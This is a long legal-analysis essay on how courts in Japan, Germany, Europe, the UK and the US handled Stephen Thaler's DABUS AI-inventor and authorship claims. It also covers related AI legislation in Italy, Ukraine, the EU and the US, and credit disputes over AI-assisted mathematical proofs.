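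There was more agreement on AI-assisted inventions. Eight of the 11 saw no need to change the test for who is an inventor. Many wanted official guidance on applying it, but many also worried that they would learn from clear guidance that they had no inventor and therefore no patent. This suggests that some companies prefer the present vagueness to a clear answer. The experts thought guidance should only reassure, since judges have the last word. One argument was that Japan needed guidance less now that the US office had withdrawn its own detailed version.

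The experts advised against writing into the Act that an invention must come from a human. Without that requirement, Japan could more easily follow other countries if they begin to protect AI-generated inventions. The experts did find that Article 79 might need rewording. It lets a business keep using an invention that somebody else later patents, provided that the business, or whoever it learned from, made the invention independently. A company whose AI system made the invention may not qualify. The academics and lawyers had no objection to protecting such a company, and many of the companies agreed, although concern also came up in the interviews that patent owners would find it harder to plan their business if rivals could make such claims. This small change would probably still be easier to pass than a new kind of patent.

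On 16 June 2026 the Japan Patent Office reported to the subcommittee that the Supreme Court had made the High Court's judgment final, that industries disagreed about autonomous inventions, and that other countries had not settled on a direction. It proposed to keep studying how capable AI is, how likely autonomous inventions are and what other countries are doing. Its paper contains no draft provision and no date for one. *AIと特許法をめぐる9つの論点* (Nakayama, 2026) lists nine issues for patent law, only some of which the two DABUS judgments address.

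The patent office has no amendment ready on the question that the judges sent to legislators, or on the subcommittee's other main agenda item, which the judges decided themselves. That item concerns companies that provide a patented online service in Japan from servers abroad, where Japanese patents normally have no effect. The office wanted to add a rule about this to the Act. On 3 March 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a dispute between the video companies Dwango and FC2, that such a service can in substance amount to use in Japan. The office still wanted a statutory rule that June, partly because case law takes a long time to settle, but Tamura told his colleagues that the matter was no longer urgent. By June 2026 the subcommittee had agreed to publish an explanatory document instead.

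### Germany and Switzerland name the human

In Germany, unlike in Japan, Thaler offered versions of the form that named himself as the inventor, besides asking to name DABUS. On 11 June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for patent cases, ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor, as courts in London, Washington and Tokyo also held. But it also ruled that an applicant who has used an AI system can and must name a human inventor, and it accepted a form on which Thaler named himself and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. Because the addition had no legal effect, the patent office could not refuse the form over it.

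The German court could do this because it required less of an inventor. A person qualifies if their contribution significantly influenced the overall result, even if the machine found the solution. The judges reasoned that no known system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. If that is right, someone has always contributed, and the remaining question is whether they contributed enough, a threshold the court did not need to define.

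The Swiss Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result in 2025. It ruled that DABUS could not be named as the inventor but that a human who had caused the system to invent could be.

After these rulings, neither legislature has much reason to act. In Japan, Thaler's account of the facts meant that nobody could patent the invention, and the judges could only point out the gap and leave it to the legislature. In Germany, the same account with one sentence changed leads to an application that names a human inventor, and the patent office can then examine whether the invention is new. A drug company whose AI system proposes a molecule can name the researcher who set the task. It doesn't need parliament to change the law, and it has good reason not to ask, since a debate might lead to a stricter test.

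In Germany, the chemist with the list of fifty molecules has a good case for naming herself as the inventor, since she chose the protein and started the search. In Japan, she would have to show that she contributed creatively to what makes the molecule technically distinctive, but the system proposed its structure. If she named herself anyway and later sued a competitor, the competitor could argue that she was not the inventor.

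The German solution's weakness is that it assumes a person always prepares or influences the AI's search, and this becomes less certain as systems choose more of their own steps. The solution can probably survive for a long time, because someone will have built the system, paid for it or given it a broad goal. But as that person's contribution shrinks, "inventor" increasingly means whoever was most closely connected to the system, and the result differs less from giving the patent to the machine's owner, which is what Thaler originally asked for.

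### Why it failed at the European Patent Office

The European Patent Office has refused Thaler twice, although its rules on inventors are in some ways easier to satisfy than Germany's.

In December 2021 the European Patent Office's appeal board considered two versions of Stephen Thaler's case. In one he named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and the board held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. In the other he named no inventor and claimed the patent as the machine's owner and creator. The board refused that too, because the European Patent Convention gives the right to a patent to the inventor or to someone who took it over from the inventor, and owning the machine did not make Thaler either of these. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting notes that the board nevertheless accepted that an AI-generated invention can be patentable. The board also knew of no case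 law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor.

Thaler partly followed this hint by naming himself as inventor in a later application, but he added a disclaimer, and the board refused the application in February 2026. On his German form, he had written that he caused a machine to invent, which is compatible with being the inventor, but on his European form he wrote that he was not the inventor.

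| Where | What Thaler put forward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office, 2021 | DABUS as inventor, or no inventor and himself as the machine's owner | Refused |
| Germany, 2024 | Himself, who had caused DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted |
| Germany, 2024 | Himself, with a statement in the patent's description that an AI system had generated the invention | Refused |
| Japan, 2025 | DABUS as inventor | Refused |
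| Switzerland, 2025 | DABUS as inventor | Refused |
| Switzerland, 2025 | A human being who had caused DABUS to invent | Accepted |
| European Patent Office, 2026 | Himself, "not an inventor under traditional criteria" | Refused |

The German court also rejected Thaler's request to name himself as inventor while adding to the description of the invention that an AI system had generated it. The judges found that this did not properly name him as inventor. The two institutions' positions are therefore closer than their results suggest. Both accept a person who used a machine as the inventor, and both refuse a form that names a person as inventor and then contradicts this.

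The European Patent Office refused Thaler's applications, which named an AI as the inventor. It does not check whether the named inventor is the real one, so other applicants can meet the requirement by writing down a researcher's name. This is why the refusals have produced no visible demand to amend the European Patent Convention, which would in any case require the agreement of its member states.

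### When a referral leads to a statute

Legislators mostly respond to people who are losing something. When the US Supreme Court let cable companies relay broadcasts for free, copyright owners lost money, and Congress changed the law. The DABUS rulings harm almost nobody, because a company that wants a patent on something an AI system proposed can name an employee as the inventor, as long as no court looks closely at what that employee did. Thaler is almost the only applicant they harm, and he could avoid the problem by naming a person on the form.

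Even the companies that care disagree. Japan's drug makers would welcome patents on inventions AI makes autonomously, while its electrical firms fear them. Legislating would mean disappointing one of these two large industries over a kind of invention that several of the companies thought was not yet possible.

Both the Japanese High Court and the British government treated international agreement as part of the question, so governments also watch one another. Japan's advisers cite Britain's decision not to legislate and the US office's change of position as reasons to wait, and a British or Korean official could now cite Japan. South Korea did its own study in 2025 and was still considering what to do.

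The subcommittee is willing to recommend changes to the same form when these obstacles are absent. The Patent Act requires the patent gazette to publish each inventor's home address next to the name. Some individuals did not want to file for that reason, and many asked the office to stop. In 2025, without a request from any court, the office proposed publishing only approximate addresses. The proposal received general support, although researchers who use the addresses for statistics will need another way to get them.

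Patent offices provide some guidance on AI inventors while legislators wait. Australia's appeal judges wanted the questions about AI inventors answered "with some urgency", but Parliament has not answered them. The Japan Patent Office reports that Australia's patent office added a passage on inventors to its manual in 2025, similar to the US guidance of 2024. The US office had withdrawn that guidance by the end of 2025. An office can change its manual that quickly because the manual does not bind a court, but for the same reason the manual cannot give applicants the certainty that a statute would.

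A court can avoid referring the question to the legislature if the statute's wording leaves it room and a human was close enough to the invention to be named as the inventor. German judges had both. Japan's Patent Act left judges about as much room, since it does not define "inventor", but Thaler had told them that DABUS worked alone, and nobody disputed it. The next Japanese case is likely to come from an ordinary company that has named an employee. Those judges will be able to read "inventor" as broadly as the German judges did or as strictly as Tamura would like, and they will probably have to choose before parliament does.

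## Have the rulings reached general AI regulation?

Legislators writing general AI laws have taken very little from the authorship and inventorship cases. Italy comes closest to an exception, because its 2025 AI law makes human authorship an explicit condition of copyright. Judges developed that condition, but in cases about newspaper extracts and photographs, not AI. Ukraine created a new right in AI output with no ruling to follow. AI policy in the European Union and the United States deals with copyright mainly in relation to training models on other people's work.

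### Italy adds the word "human"

Italy's Copyright Act of 1941 protected creative works "dell'ingegno", meaning of the intellect. The country's general AI law, Law 132 of 2025, took effect on 10 October 2025. Its Article 25 amended the Act to protect works of the "human" intellect, which rules out copyright in AI-generated works (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). The article also confirms that works made with AI tools are protected, as long as they result from the author's intellectual work.

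Italy's highest court had touched on the subject in January 2023. Chiara Biancheri, an architect, had sued the public broadcaster RAI in Genoa in 2018 for using *The Scent of the Night*, her digital picture of a fractal flower, as scenery for the 2016 Sanremo song festival (Corte di Cassazione, 2023). She won at trial and on appeal. RAI then objected that software had generated the picture. According to Posteraro (2023), the judges held this argument inadmissible because RAI had not raised it in the lower courts.

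The judges commented on Biancheri's use of software anyway. In a passage that the University of Palermo's *Diritto d'autore e intelligenza artificiale* (2026) quotes, they wrote that her admission of it was not enough to defeat her claim. They added that using software is compatible with making a protected work, though a court would have to examine the creativity more strictly.

QuotidianoPiù (2023), an Italian legal news service, reported this as a ruling on a work created by AI. The quoted passage mentions only software, and the remark did not affect the outcome because RAI had raised its argument too late. Posteraro thinks the order leads to the same conclusion as the US Copyright Office's refusal to register Thaler's picture, that copyright can belong to a person who contributes but not to a machine. That is a fair reading of the principle, although neither decision shows how large the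 contribution must be.

Article 25 fits the court's remark well, but nothing in the drafting record examined here connects the two. The Italian Senate research staff's June 2024 briefing on the bill cites no judgment in its entry on the copyright article. The next entry, on criminal offences, cites three Cassation rulings about fake social media profiles, so the staff were willing to cite case law where they thought it helped. The government gave its reasons for the bill in an impact analysis, published in the Italian Senate's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). It wanted people to decide which decisions to hand over to AI systems and to oversee every stage of developing and using those systems. A rule that authors must be human would suit that programme even if the drafters did not know of Biancheri's case.

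The rule in Article 25 of Italy's AI law is older than the law itself. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009), a case about extracts from newspaper articles, that copyright protects the author's own intellectual creation. In *Painer* (2011), a case about a portrait photograph, it explained that authors put their personality into a work through free and creative choices. Panetta (2026) argues that these rulings, together with Italy's requirement of intellectual work, already kept purely algorithmic output out of copyright. Wolters Kluwer's *New Italian Law on AI* also connects Article 25 to these rulings, and reads *Painer* as excluding anything that results only from a technical process.

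Article 25 therefore codifies a rule that courts made in cases that did not involve AI. Thaler's defeats were in the news while the Italian government drafted its bill, but the result would probably have been the same if he had never filed anything.

Lawyers disagree about how much the change settles. Mondaq's *Italy's landmark AI law* says protection for works made wholly by AI is still an open question in both Italian and EU law. That is hard to reconcile with the word "human", at least for copyright. Parliament could still create a separate right for such works outside copyright.

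Wolters Kluwer makes a better criticism, that Article 25 sets no threshold for the human contribution. The University of Palermo's teaching slides call the issue "a question of doses" and suggest that the person must prevail over the tool, judged by control of the inputs and evaluation of the outputs. Jason Allen could claim to have done both with his Midjourney picture. An Italian judge could accept that claim or hold that Midjourney had made the free and creative choices. Legislators have left this decision to judges, whereas judges in the DABUS cases referred a question to legislators.

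### Ukraine creates a right without an author

Ukraine's parliament adopted a new copyright law on 1 December 2022, and it took effect a month later. Article 33 covers objects that differ from existing ones and that a computer program generates "without the direct participation of an individual" (English translation from WIPO Lex). These objects have no author, so nobody has an author's personal rights, such as the right to be named. The law does grant the economic rights of a copyright owner, but for 25 years instead of the usual 70 after the author's death. A picture that a program generated in 2023 is protected until the end of 2048. Lawyers call this kind of right *sui generis*, meaning "of its own kind".

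Ukraine's right belongs to whoever owns the rights in the program or lawfully uses it. This is close to what Thaler wanted from the doctrine of accession, except that Ukraine's right covers texts, music and pictures but not inventions.

There is no sign that Ukraine was responding to Thaler's cases. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) traces the idea to Britain's 1988 provisions on computer-generated works and dates the draft to before June 2022. Mayidanyk, in *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, a 2021 article on the draft, compares it with the EU's Database Directive, which protects substantial investment in databases even if they are not original. She thinks protecting investment is the only possible justification for such a right in AI output. Both models were legislation, and no Ukrainian court had ruled on AI output.

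No court appears to have applied Ukraine's sui generis right in AI-generated outputs. Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, found no such case. Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report no landmark copyright decision on AI of any kind.

Shtefan explains that Ukraine's new law takes its definition of originality from the European ruling in *Painer*, which leaves a program's own output outside copyright. Ukraine's legislators accepted that result and added a second, weaker right for that output. The US Copyright Office has since advised against such a right.

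The IPKat points out that Article 33 names both the program's authors and its users as possible owners without making clear which of them prevails, although a contract can settle the matter. The right also depends on respect for the rights in any protected works used to generate the object, which the IPKat takes to include works used to train the program. Someone who makes a picture with a public image generator usually doesn't know what its developer trained it on, so a defendant could dispute the right in almost any lawsuit. Ukraine's data mining exception covers only research, so it does not help a commercial developer.

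The first registrations did not test any of this. In 2024 Ukraine's intellectual property office announced that it had registered several books with AI-generated pictures, including the image collection *Easter cards*, a children's book and a poetry book. The register does not cover the new right. The editor of *Easter cards* registered it as a collective work, which protects the selection and arrangement. Kristina Kashtanova got much the same protection for *Zarya of the Dawn* in the United States without a special law.

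Shtefan also doubts that the right serves a purpose. Its supporters want to encourage investment in AI, but generative AI attracted $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, while most countries gave its output no protection. This is a strong argument against the claim that developers need the incentive. The argument is weaker for people who spend money on AI output after generating it, such as a publisher that edits and markets a book, though ordinary copyright already covers much of what a publisher adds. Shtefan proposes narrowing the right, while the IPKat expects that Ukraine will have to amend it before joining the EU, which has no such right.

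### What the EU and Japan regulate instead

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties according to the risk that a system poses. Of the duties that the Italian Senate's briefing lists for suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, two concern copyright. A supplier must respect copyright owners' refusals to allow data mining of their works, and it must publish a summary of the material it used for training. The first duty refers to a 2019 EU directive, and Mondaq links that duty to Recital 105 and Article 53 of the Act. Both duties concern the material used to train a model rather than the authorship of its output.

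The European Parliament took up authorship in a separate document, a non-binding resolution of 20 October 2020 on intellectual property and AI. Parliament distinguished AI-assisted from AI-generated creations and doubted that AI-generated ones could have copyright, because originality is linked to a natural person. Aliprandi reprints part of the resolution in a book on artificial authors, alongside Biancheri's case and the European Patent Office's announcement of its DABUS rulings.

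The Italian government apparently thought the AI Act left authorship to national law. In its impact analysis, the government explained that it had deliberately added no rules on matters the Act covers, yet its bill contained a rule on authors.

Timing also limited what the drafters of the AI Act could have borrowed from court rulings. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before any appeal court had ruled on DABUS. The EU's top court had not ruled on AI authorship either. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the first generative AI case to reach that court, which is about news summaries, had got only as far as an adviser's opinion in November 2026.

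The EU AI Act's closest provision to the authorship cases is Article 50, on transparency. It requires companies to mark what their systems generate so that software can detect it, and a code of practice explains how. A company need not mark output if its system only assisted with standard editing or did not substantially change what the user supplied. This exemption resembles the distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated works, but it depends on how much the system altered the material rather than on what the person contributed, which is the test in copyright law. In the EU, the company supplying the generator would have to mark a picture like Li Yunkai's even though Li counted as its author. China's labelling rules also apply whether or not a picture has an author.

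Japan's AI promotion act of May 2025 lets the government investigate companies and give them guidance, but gives it little power to enforce that guidance. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the act. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would add penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to guard against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The Japanese judges' request for legislation on AI inventions went to the patent office, which advises on a different law.

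### What the White House leaves to the courts

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals for a national AI law, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The only copyright dispute it asks Congress to leave to the courts is whether training AI models on copyrighted material is fair use, the American defence that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. The administration believes that such training is lawful and accepts that others disagree. It supports "allowing the Courts to resolve this issue" and asks Congress to do nothing that would affect the outcome.

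The framework contains no recommendation on who can be an author or an inventor. Its other proposals on copyright and creators also concern training and imitation. Under the framework, Congress should consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, but should not decide when a company needs a licence. Congress should also consider protecting people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news.

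The White House also recommends that Congress monitor copyright precedents and consider whether gaps remain in the protection of "content creators". This could include authorship if Congress read it broadly, and a ruling in Allen's case would be such a precedent. But the recommendation follows proposals to protect creators from AI companies, while Allen is asking for rights in what an AI company's product made.

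The White House is asking Congress to wait for judges, the reverse of the usual referral. Treating fair use and inventorship differently makes some sense. American judges developed fair use before Congress codified it in 1976, and they decide it by weighing the facts of each use, whereas the word "individual" in the Patent Act left them little to weigh. The proposal also suits AI developers, who can keep training models while the lawsuits continue, though they may have to pay damages later.

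Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of the president's party, released a draft bill two days earlier that differed from the framework on copyright protection and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Some states have legislated on whether an AI system can be a legal person, a question that sounds closer to DABUS. Idaho ruled this out in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, which suggests legislators were more worried about lawsuits on behalf of animals and rivers than about patents. These laws could not decide who counts as an inventor or author, because federal law governs patents and copyright.

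### Is AI a tool with a person behind it?

A copyright case decides who may stop others from copying a picture, while a safety law decides who must prevent harm. A regulator can therefore order a company to test a model without knowing who owns its output. The Italian Senate's briefing describes the AI Act's requirements for companies whose models pose systemic risks, which include trying to make the model misbehave, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. These requirements apply whether or not the model's output has an author. The judges also worked from the details of older statutes, which offer little to someone writing a safety rule.

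One could argue that the rulings have had more influence than citations show. The US patent office and judges in Beijing have both described AI as a tool, and the German court assumed that a person is always involved. On this view, the cases established that AI is a tool and that the law concerns the human behind it, and later AI laws assume both.

The Italian law offers the best support. Article 24 gives the government twelve months to write rules on criminal liability for offences involving AI, and requires it to consider how much control the person actually had over the system. Another article lets judges, in some circumstances, increase the penalty for crimes committed using AI. Similarly, Article 50 of the AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

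| Text | Whom it rewards or holds responsible | Does it fit the idea of a tool with a person behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 25 | The author whose intellectual work produced the result | Yes |
| Italy, Article 24 on criminal liability | People and organisations, according to their control | Yes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The company that supplies the model | Only in part; the user is not the one responsible |
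| Japan's planned amendments | Providers of advanced AI services | Only in part, for the same reason |
| White House framework | Not the developer, if somebody else misuses its model | Yes |
| Ukraine, Article 33 | The program's owner or lawful user, without any creative contribution | No |

The table shows some agreement between the rulings and general AI regulation, but this is weak evidence of influence. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required human oversight of high-risk systems. In Italy, the Senate briefing's summary of the principles in the government's 2024 bill did not include the reference to a person's control, so it entered the text later. No record discussed here links that addition to an authorship case.

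The DABUS rulings also give little support to the idea that AI is a tool, because the courts assumed that the machine had invented by itself. The comparison with a tool comes from older copyright cases about photographers, and from later decisions by intellectual property offices and courts in cases where a person had used AI. The comparison is limited even in those cases. Regulators impose duties on the companies behind powerful models partly because those models may do harm that no user intended, which is not a risk people normally associate with a camera.

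Control also works differently in the two fields. Someone who lets an AI system write a program unsupervised loses copyright in the code, which does the public little harm. But if people were blamed only for what they controlled, someone who let an AI system run a chemical plant unsupervised could escape blame by not paying attention. Article 24 addresses this by also directing the government to create offences for failing to take safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI, if the failure puts lives or public safety in real danger.

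## What could judges learn about AI from these cases?

The DABUS judgments contain very little evidence about AI. Judges in country after country took Thaler's word that a machine had invented a food container and a flashing light by itself, then decided the legal consequences. Judges and officials have learned more from disputes over pictures that people made with AI tools, because those disputes were about what the person had done.

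### An invention nobody examined

The Artificial Inventor Project claims that if DABUS had been a human being, it would have been the sole inventor under American and British law. That conclusion depends on Thaler's written statement that nobody had set the machine the problem. An opponent could have tested this statement by asking what the training material contained, how many ideas the system produced, and who chose these two as worth patenting. The project itself says Thaler was the developer, user and owner of DABUS, so he would have been the person to cross-examine.

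Nobody in these cases tested Stephen Thaler's claim that his AI system, DABUS, had made the inventions autonomously. The UK Supreme Court took his account as true because the patent office had no power to question it. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that nobody explored what "generated autonomously" means. In Japan, the Intellectual Property High Court recorded that the parties did not dispute whether an AI system had made the invention autonomously. The Australian and American offices did not contest Thaler's statement that he was not the inventor.

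The judges in London and Tokyo chose their words to avoid endorsing Thaler's account. Lord Kitchin wrote "technical advance" instead of "invention" and "generate" instead of "devise" because he did not want to prejudge whether a machine can invent. The Japanese judges used Thaler's phrase "AI invention" as an abbreviation, but noted that they were not assuming a machine's output can be an invention.

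The courts reasonably decided the cases by assuming that Thaler's claims about his machine were true. If he loses even on that assumption, nobody needs to spend weeks finding out whether he is right. But judges who decide cases this way learn nothing about the machine.

Some judges in Australia, Germany and the European Patent Office had doubts, but they had no evidence about DABUS with which to test them. In his filings, Thaler told the British office that DABUS had worked entirely alone, the German office that he had caused it to generate the inventions, and an American court that he was the author of a picture because he had built and used the system that made it. These statements can all be true, because whether a machine worked "autonomously" depends on which human acts count, and a trial would have had to decide which ones do.

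### Which disputes reach a judge

Even if a court had examined DABUS, judges might not have learned much about AI in general. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the cases people take to trial are not a fair sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain Priest and Klein's model and review its later history in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

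Imagine placing every dispute of some kind along a line, according to how far the defendant departed from what the law requires. The legal standard is a point on the line. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of it and the defendant wins every case on the other. Both parties know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies. From that estimate each works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

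P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

P<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, and P<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of that chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of a settlement, and J is the damages at stake.

Suppose the damages are £100,000, a trial would cost £40,000 in all and a settlement £10,000. Settling saves £30,000, or 30% of the damages, so the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. In Klerman and Lee's figures, a plaintiff who thinks her case lies exactly on the standard puts her chance at 50%. If the defendant's estimate of the facts is lower by one standard deviation (a measure of how large the parties' errors usually are), he puts her chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both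 estimates shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but they put her chance at 2.2% and 0.1%. The gap is about two points, so they settle.

Trials therefore come mostly from close cases. Klerman and Lee report that nearly every later model and most of the data support the general claim that tried cases are not a random sample. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials under certain conditions, has had only modest support.

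The US Copyright Office's dealings with AI users fit the general claim quite well. When the Office offers to register a work without its AI-generated parts, the offer is something like a settlement, and most applicants accept. Jason Allen and Ankit Sahni refused and went to court. Their claims are much closer than Thaler's to the line between what can and can't be copyrighted, so they are useful for locating that line, though they are a poor guide to how most people use AI.

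Thaler's patent cases don't fit Priest and Klein's model. His claim was far from the legal borderline, so under the model it should have ended early. The UK office invited him to file corrected forms naming a person, but he sent another naming DABUS. Priest and Klein considered parties with unequal stakes, but they predicted that a plaintiff with more to gain would win more than half the time, and Thaler has lost almost everywhere. The parties in their model weigh damages against costs, but Thaler wanted a ruling, which no office could give him as a compromise. Judges therefore got a case that was neither typical nor close.

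Courts and offices in many of the 18 jurisdictions where Thaler applied have given an opinion on the law, but they all considered the same two inventions and his account of them. The cases provide only one untested example of how AI systems contribute to inventions. Kitchin said the campaign's limited success elsewhere did not help the patent office, because the appeal depended on the British Act.

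The Artificial Inventor Project also says that other people had claimed before Thaler that an AI system generated a patentable invention, and that he was the first to disclose this proactively during the application. Nobody knows how many applicants have not disclosed an AI system's role, and judges don't hear about those systems unless somebody later sues.

### What one case does to a rule

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Many lawyers agree that judges make better rules when they have real people and facts in front of them. Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that the facts may do more harm than good. A judge deciding a dispute naturally focuses on its particular features and may not notice if the case is unrepresentative. Her rule will then govern people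 whose situations are quite different.

Emily Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, largely accepts this and summarises the psychology behind it. People overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind. They also tend to describe a problem by its most striking feature and overlook the others. Judges can also go wrong because they want a result that looks fair to the parties before them.

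The lawyers in the DABUS cases argued about whether a machine can be an inventor, so the courts had little reason to ask how much a person must contribute to count as one.

Schauer says his argument that a case's facts can distort the rules is strongest where a court lays down a rule that is precise and hard to override. The rule that inventors must be human is like that, but it is older than DABUS, so Thaler's facts can't have shaped it. They are more likely to have distorted the new part, Kitchin's ruling against patents on what a machine generated autonomously. He based it on one man's unexamined account and left "autonomously" undefined. A drug company whose AI system proposed a molecule after a researcher typed one sentence cannot tell from the judgment whether it is affected.

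Kitchin limited the damage with his remark about using DABUS as a tool, and Judge Stark left AI-assisted inventions out of the American ruling. Both came close to following Schauer's advice for a new subject, to decide the first case narrowly and put off general rules until judges have seen more. The distortion is therefore smaller than Schauer's argument might suggest. But because the rulings are narrow, they hardly help people with ordinary cases.

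Schauer, drawing on Priest and Klein, also worries that once a ruling makes a type of case look clear, people stop fighting over it, even if the ruling was mistaken, so judges get few chances to reconsider. Something similar is happening with AI inventors, since applicants now have a strong reason to name a human inventor. The rule may still be right, but the applications that could have shown judges how it works in practice now look like all the others.

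Sherwin replies to Schauer that judges rarely think about one case alone. They read earlier decisions and look for similar facts, which shows them a wider range of situations. She says she has no data to support this argument. The DABUS cases support it only weakly, since their precedents were disputes among people and companies over who had the idea. Copyright judges had more relevant precedents, which involved a photographer and his camera, a client and her programmers, and a man who told a printer how to combine several maps. In each, one person directed work that a machine or somebody else carried out, as also happens when someone writes prompts.

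### How long the answers took

Judges also considered the facts of Thaler's cases late. The table shows the number of whole months from his first filing to the end of each case. For Japan, the count starts with his international application. For the US copyright case, it starts on 3 November 2018, the application date given by the Copyright Office's Review Board.

| Case | First filing | End of the case | Total | Time after the office's final refusal |
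|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK patents | 17 October 2018 | 20 December 2023 | 5 years 2 months | 4 years |
| Japanese patent | 17 September 2019 | 4 March 2026 | 6 years 5 months | 4 years 4 months |
| US copyright | 3 November 2018 | 2 March 2026 | 7 years 3 months | 4 years |

The time after the final refusal is nearly the same in all three countries. Most of the difference between the totals comes from how long the patent offices took, and some from how long Thaler took. In Japan, he took almost eleven months to start the national stage of his application. The patent office then took almost a year to order him to name a human inventor. After it refused the application, he asked for an administrative review, and the Commissioner whose decision was under review took nearly nine months to turn him down. Thaler sued five months later.

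AI changed a great deal while these cases were in court. Thaler filed his first British application four years before ChatGPT was released, and the UK Supreme Court ruled a year after its release. In July 2025, between the Japanese High Court's judgment and the end of that case, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point for AI in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, eight months after the Japanese and American cases ended, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he posted four pages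 of text and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof.

None of this progress could come up in the DABUS cases, because their facts dated from 2018 and 2019 and the parties had no reason to introduce newer ones.

The delay did little harm to the rule on human inventors, because that rule depends on who can hold rights, not on how capable AI is. It matters more for court or office statements about what AI can do, such as the German judges' view that a person always prepares or influences the search.

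In 2018, an invention with no human contribution was a far-fetched example, and judges could easily have refused to consider it until a real one appeared. Such inventions now look much more likely, and the DABUS rulings already show how several countries' laws treat them. Even if Thaler's assumption was false when he made it, it may have led the courts to answer a useful question early.

### Who gets the credit for a proof

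AI systems in mathematics already do much of the work that DABUS supposedly did, and mathematicians have had to settle questions of credit without a court. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November the share acknowledging AI was about half, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The article also describes wide disagreement over authorship. OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for humans.

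OpenAI's authorship practice became an issue in May 2026 with its paper on the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the blog had named the researchers who prompted the system and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

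A patent applicant couldn't do that, because inventors must be human. The company would have to decide whether the prompters, the checkers or the people who built the model had conceived the invention. Copyright law is more flexible, since in both the United States and China a company can be the author of what its staff write. But neither body of law lets anyone own the theorem, because patent law excludes mathematical discoveries as such and copyright covers a paper's wording but not its result. Most of these arguments will probably never reach a judge.

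The DABUS courts never had to choose between an AI's developer, user and owner, because Thaler was all three. In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a line of research it learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, its coding tool, had played a part. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports his allegation that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge left off as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. OpenAI says it did not access the two men's user data in pursuing the proof, but it could not completely rule out an indirect connection through de-identified data. A court hearing a dispute like this would need to know what the model's training data contained and which records the company's staff could see, and Thaler's cases gave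 judges no practice in asking for either.

Students have similar fears. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that when undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest to solve open problems with AI, several thousand people signed a letter warning that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered $1 million in computing credits but are no longer sponsors.

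Evidence of this kind can also be hard to assess. In August 2026 Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper he had written using Claude. Another mathematician, Abouzaid, told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. If experts need weeks to judge whether a proof works, a court would need their help to judge which parts of it a person contributed.

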